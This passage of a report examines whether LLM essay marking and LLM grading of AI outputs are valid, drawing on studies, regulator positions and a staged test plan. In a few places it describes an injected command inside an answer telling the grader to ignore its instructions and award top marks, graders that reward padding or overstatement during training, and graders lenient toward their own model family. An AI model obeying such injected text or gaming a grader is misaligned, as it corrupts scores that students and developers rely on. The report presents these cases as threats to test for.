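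Shared errors also affect students differently from one teacher's errors. A teacher's dislike of informal English affects only her own classes, and her students will have other teachers. If a whole country used one LLM that marked down informal English, the effect on the average grade might be no larger, but the same students would lose marks in every subject and every year.

### Which validity each use needs

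| Use | Validity it needs |
|---|---|
| Ranking essays or applicants | Predictive validity for their order, among the kind of people on the list |
| Pass or fail | Predictive validity for the score itself near the pass mark; construct validity as well if a pass certifies a skill |
| Feedback | Construct validity for each separate score |
| Research coding | Construct validity in every group the researchers compare |
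| Comparing AI systems | Predictive validity for an overall ranking; construct validity for claims about particular qualities |
| Training AI systems | Construct validity that lasts as the system learns to score higher |

Ranking is the least demanding use of scores. Grading everyone equally harshly doesn't change the order, although a penalty for non-native phrasing would move some people down the list. With a pass mark, harshness matters too, because it can change who passes. A college may need only a forecast to decide whom to admit, but employers use a certificate of English as evidence that its holder can write English, so the score has to measure that ability.

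To get useful feedback, the student with the unsourced traffic figures needs an evidence score that reflects her evidence. The timeliness score shows that predictive validity can't replace this, because advice works only if changing the named quality changes the result.

In research coding, an LLM scores texts and researchers analyse the scores as data. Suppose researchers want to know whether a course improves argumentative writing. The course improves only language, by half a standard deviation. Experts who give argument a weight of 0.8 and language 0.2 would record a gain of 0.1. An LLM with these weights reversed would record 0.4, making the course look four times as effective. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the LLM would exaggerate every student's gain in the same way.

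The sales study shows how comparisons of AI systems can go wrong. In a pilot with 15 conversations, Claude gave AI agents a slightly higher average total than human agents (2.62 against 2.47), largely because the AI agents scored much better on memory. None of the AI conversations led to a sale. The researchers had picked human conversations that ended in a purchase, so the pilot can't show that people sell better. But if memory really is unrelated to purchases, a company that chose between agents by their totals would be giving weight to a quality that doesn't help it sell.

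Training is the most demanding use of a grader because the AI system changes in response to the scores. A grader may agree with experts on the answers a system gives today and still reward padding or confident overstatement, which those answers rarely contain. Once training makes padding and overstatement common, the earlier agreement is no longer evidence that the grader rewards better answers.

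## What should be shown before LLM scores are used?

Before a university counts an LLM's marks, it should justify each step from the student's essay to her grade, with the most rigorous tests for the steps most likely to fail. Agreement with human marks supports only some of these steps. Ofqual, the regulator of exams in England, doesn't allow AI to be the only marker of the qualifications it regulates.

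### From an essay to a degree

*Argument-based validation* is a method for organising this evidence. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2024) traces it to work Michael Kane published from 1992 onwards. The tester first writes down every inference that leads from a person's performance to a decision, along with the assumptions behind it. The tester then checks those assumptions, starting with the most doubtful, because one failed inference is enough to make the decision unjustified.

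Suppose an LLM gives a second-year student's essay 58 out of 100. The mark counts towards her degree, and 60 is the boundary for an upper second.

| Link | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Essay to mark | The LLM applied the marking criteria | It rewarded polished language and missed the unsourced figures |
| This mark to her usual mark | Another run, marker or question would have given about the same mark | The question happened to be on her weakest topic |
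| Usual mark to ability | Her marks reflect how well she argues from evidence | Software improved the writing |
| Ability to degree class | A 58 justifies a lower second, and the university can defend it | The mark is too imprecise, or no expert ever judged the essay |

Repeated runs of one LLM usually agree, so that part of the second link is fairly strong. The first and last links look weaker. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, LLMs did best at Cambridge, where their typical error was 7.3 marks. If such errors averaged zero and were normally distributed, an essay that people would mark at 58 would have about a 40% chance of getting 60 or more from the LLMs. Some of that error comes from the human marks, but the student still needs a defensible result.

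The last link also has a legal side. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles students' complaints, can't consider academic judgement. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that universities have this protection only if an expert has formed a view of the work, and that students can dispute who or what decided a mark, because that is a question of fact. In a 2025 case, a student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The adjudicator reasonably preferred the marker's account to an AI detector's result, but a marker who had started from an LLM's mark would have to give a different account.

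Having a lecturer check the LLM's mark doesn't fully solve this problem. Wonkhe describes an experiment that gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of work with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as either a colleague's or an AI's. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' corrections were 22% further from the right mark if it was labelled as an AI's. When it was too generous, the label made no difference. The LLMs that Corsi and colleagues tested usually marked lower than people, so the harsh marks that teachers corrected less well may be the more common errors.

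A lecturer who marks the essay before seeing the LLM's mark avoids this influence, but then the LLM saves no marking time. It can still help by flagging essays on which the two marks differ.

### Evidence for different kinds of scoring

Casabianca and colleagues compared the evidence that a testing organisation needs for human raters, programs with hand-built features, and LLMs. The table gives some of the main differences.

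| | Human raters | Hand-built features | Prompted LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the rubric | Training, a qualifying test and monitoring | Expert review of each feature and its weight | Reasons for choosing the model and prompt; expert review of the explanations it gives |
| Consistency | Two raters score a sample of answers | The same features always give the same score | Repeated scoring of the same answers over time |
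| Fairness | Agreement between raters in each group of students | Human and machine scores compared by group; checks that features work alike across groups | Human and machine scores compared by group; information about the model's training data and known biases |

A prompted LLM has no explicit link to human ratings, so its users can't draw on the evidence for those ratings and need more evidence of their own. They also can't assume that it will give the same work the same score each time. In tests by Casabianca and colleagues with the temperature at 0, a fine-tuned Llama model was perfectly consistent, but GPT-4 was not.

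They then tried to gather this evidence for GPT-4, now an old model, on writing tasks from TOEFL, the GRE (for applicants to graduate school) and Praxis Core (for trainee teachers). GPT-4 received the question, the rubric and the answer, but no scored examples. They compared its scores with those from e-rater, a program with hand-built features that ETS already used.

| Test | QWK with human scores: GPT-4 | QWK with human scores: e-rater | Correlation with second rater: first rater | Correlation with second rater: GPT-4 | Correlation with second rater: GPT-4 and e-rater averaged |
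|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Praxis Core | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| TOEFL | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

On TOEFL, GPT-4 correlated more strongly with the second human rater than the first human rater did, but that result comes from only 123 answers. Across a larger set of 339, its correlation with human ratings was 0.61. Content experts judged GPT-4's reasons for its scores to be accurate for 65% of the responses they reviewed.

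Much of the other evidence was missing. The sample was too small to compare groups of students, and the researchers hadn't repeated the scoring at different times, analysed off-topic answers or compared GPT-4's scores with the multiple-choice sections. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to report GPT-4's scores on their own, and said they would keep e-rater. They also warned that expert reviews and other checks can make an LLM cost more than it first appears to.

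### What regulators require

According to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, Ofqual's definition of an assessor requires a person who can make judgements, which excludes AI as a sole marker. This rule covers qualifications such as GCSEs and A levels, but universities award their own degrees and need their own rules. For example, the University of Birmingham's *Principles on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Support Grading* say that external examiners should consider samples of the work and the grading decisions when AI supports marking that counts towards a degree.

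Ofqual set out its thinking in a January 2026 working paper, *Principles of AI use in marking*, in which Williamson writes that agreement with human marks is not enough on its own. Williamson finds no general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications and asks for evidence about the particular qualification, its students and its question types. The more the AI influences the result, the more evidence its use requires.

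Williamson is more positive about AI as a check on human marking, and Ofqual particularly supports work on this use. The paper does not specify how much human involvement is enough. Ofqual's position does not seem to have changed since, and Wonkhe was still relying on the January paper in October.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, document how the system works, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy. The Act can exempt a system that only checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from her usual grading pattern. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, so the date may have changed. The Act doesn't mention construct validity, and an LLM could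 meet a requirement for accuracy just by matching human marks.

### Giving each criterion its own place

One way to keep scores tied to the construct is to restrict what each part of a scoring system can influence. Huang and colleagues describe such a design in the Duolingo English Test, which Nitin Madnani, Phoebe Mulcaire and Danwei Cai documented in 2026. The test divides its construct into subconstructs and gives each one its own slot in the scoring system. A neural network feature can affect the score only through its subconstruct's slot.

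Suppose a total score is weighted 40% content, 30% vocabulary and 30% grammar. If an LLM-derived feature raises the content score by one point, the total rises by 0.4 points, and the vocabulary and grammar scores stay the same. The designers can therefore see which score the feature affects and limit its influence.

The slots can't guarantee that the feature measures content. If it rewards fluent prose, the score will count fluency as content, so someone still has to test the feature with edited answers. Huang and colleagues use the design only as a contrast with the models they studied, and give no figures for its accuracy or cost. But it requires more work than a single prompt, because the developers have to define the subconstructs, build features for each and choose the weights.

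### Grain calibration

Another method splits the construct into questions small enough for an LLM to answer reliably. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, calls it grain calibration and proposes it for researchers who use LLMs to code texts. It works as follows:

1. Give the LLM the full definition of the construct in one prompt and compare its answers with human codes.
2. Split the construct into yes-or-no questions, using the theory behind it. The LLM answers each one separately and quotes the passage that supports its answer.
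3. Combine the answers by an explicit rule.
4. Compare the accuracy of the combined answers with that of the single prompt.
5. Use the errors to revise the questions, and repeat.

For the essay about the main street, the questions could include whether the argument relies on traffic figures, whether the essay gives a source for them, and whether they support its claim. The answers would be yes, no and yes. If the rule required a yes to all three for a high evidence score, the student would lose marks for the missing source and could see why.

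In this first paper, the rule is a regression that researchers fit to human codes. They then check its weights against the theory. If one vocabulary question decided nearly every case, for example, they would know the questions needed work. The paper contains no data of its own.

A month later, Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, tested the method on AMALIA, a publicly funded Portuguese model with 9 billion parameters. The task was to decide whether 748 Reddit comments, translated into European Portuguese, expressed a moral concern with authority. This time the rule was fixed in advance. A comment qualified if it met either condition:

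- It referred to an authority or the social order, and either took a stance on obedience or judged someone's conduct in power or fitness for it.
- It took a stance on hierarchy, tradition or order as values.

The table shows F<sub>1</sub>, which is 1 if a model finds every comment that people coded as authority and flags no others.

| Model | Language of instructions | Single prompt | Separate questions | Difference |
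|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA | Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| AMALIA | English | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | English | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | English | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

With a single prompt, AMALIA matched human codes nearly as well as the much larger models, but its accuracy fell by half or more when it was asked separate questions. Pita concludes that the theory can account for only about half of its performance, and that the rest probably comes from shortcuts such as associating political vocabulary with authority.

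Another possible explanation is that AMALIA was bad at answering the separate questions. In the main test, it answered yes to the first question, whether the comment referred to an authority or the social order, for only 18% of comments, although people had coded about half as authority. Even if every yes had been correct, F<sub>1</sub> could not have exceeded 0.53 unless the second condition caught more cases. A failure at this step would lower the combined score regardless of how the model reached its answers to the single prompt.

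Pita offers some more direct evidence of shortcuts. AMALIA flagged 46 comments that all the human coders had rejected, and a panel of LLM readers attributed 36 of these errors to surface cues, such as moral outrage or the mere presence of an authority figure. But the readers initially agreed on only 63% of their judgements. A small difference wouldn't be conclusive either, because GPT-OSS's result shows that it can identify authority by answering the theory's questions, but not that it does so when given the single prompt.

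The AMALIA study cost €30 and took about 90 minutes of human reading, because the human codes and the questions already existed. The questions had gone through seven rounds of revision. A university starting from scratch would have to pay experts to write questions and mark essays, and each essay would need several requests to the LLM.

Splitting can also make scores less accurate, as it did for all three models here and in RAND's tests of graders. But Casabianca and colleagues cite research in which scoring traits separately and averaging them worked better than one simple prompt. A university should therefore try both methods on its own essays. For a model like GPT-OSS, a loss of 0.028 might be acceptable if it makes each decision traceable. With a loss as large as AMALIA's, the separate answers would be too unreliable for marks or feedback.

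### A test plan

The university can run these tests in sequence, starting with those that need the fewest resources. It should set the passing standard for each in advance and stop if the LLM fails a test that matters for the planned use.

| Step | What to find out | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Match | Whether the LLM agrees with an expert as well as another expert does | About 400 essays, each marked independently by at least two experts and not used to choose the prompt |
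| 2. Severity | How far its marks are too high or too low, especially near grade boundaries | The same essays, with extra ones near each boundary |
| 3. Structure | Whether it separates the criteria as experts do | Two experts' scores for each criterion, including essays with uneven strengths |
| 4. Edits | Whether its scores change when quality changes, and stay put when it doesn't | Pairs of essays for which experts have confirmed what changed |
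| 5. Subgroups | Whether it is harsher on some students | Expert marks for about 200 essays from each group |
| 6. Outcomes | Whether its marks predict later work | The same students' later essays, marked by people who haven't seen the LLM's marks |
| 7. Re-checks | Whether a new model or prompt changes the results | A fixed set of expert-marked essays, plus new ones each year |

The figure of 400 essays is based on how precisely a correlation can be estimated. If the LLM correlates 0.70 with an expert on 100 essays, the 95% interval is about 0.58 to 0.79. With 400 essays, it is about 0.65 to 0.75. If the difference between the LLM's mark and the expert's typically varies by 7.3 marks, 400 essays are also enough to estimate the LLM's average severity to within about 0.7 marks. The university can use anchor essays to correct a steady bias, but it should test the correction on other essays.

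The structure test should also check that each step up the scale reflects a real difference in what is being measured. In *Rating the Raters*, nine LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, agreed well about whether online comments called for violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. But the thresholds between the possible answers were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably mean a more violent comment. A university might similarly find that work its LLM scores 4 for evidence is no better on that criterion than work it scores 3. If the LLM merges the criteria, the university could try scoring each one in a separate request, then repeat the test.

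The university should report invariance and sensitivity to the edits separately, and grade each version several times. It should also add attacks that would work only on an LLM. Casabianca and colleagues suggest an answer containing a command to ignore the model's instructions and award the highest score. When they tried this, it worked on some LLMs but not others.

Comparing groups takes more data than most pilots have. A university needs about 210 essays from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-mark difference in severity between them, again assuming that errors have a standard deviation of 7.3 marks. It should compare essays of equal quality, because an LLM that pulls every mark towards the middle will look harsher on whichever group writes better.

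Later outcomes take at least a year to collect. In the meantime, the LLM can mark essays alongside lecturers without its marks counting. This gives the university a record of how often lecturers who haven't seen the LLM's mark place an essay in a different degree class than the LLM does.

After an update, the LLM should mark the fixed essays again. Casabianca and colleagues recommend using the same answers each time so that a change in scores can't come from a change in the students. If the student population changes, the fixed set needs updating too. Even a more capable model could shift every grade. Across 33 LLMs in *Rating the Raters*, models with higher scores on a general intelligence index tended to have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful (r = 0.52), though the same pattern may not hold for essays.

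### When an AI system produced the work

The same tests apply when an LLM grades another AI system's output, but some of the data change. The experts have to score outputs from every system being compared, including the strongest. If some outputs are too difficult for the available experts to judge, the developer needs tasks with checkable answers, such as code with hidden tests.

Here the subgroups are the AI systems and the kinds of request they handle. A grader that is lenient towards systems from its own model family will distort the ranking, so the developer should compare how severely it grades those systems and others.

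Edits are easier to produce because a developer can insert a known bug or a false citation into thousands of outputs. Outcomes may also arrive within days, for example when a customer returns with a problem the AI system had supposedly solved.

Re-checking an LLM grader is harder during training because the work it grades changes as well as the grader. Re-scoring a fixed set of old outputs can show that the grader has become harsher, but not that the newly trained system produces outputs the grader wrongly rewards. Experts therefore need to score new outputs throughout training, without seeing the LLM's scores. If the LLM's scores keep rising while the experts' scores stay flat, the developer should stop using that grader for training.
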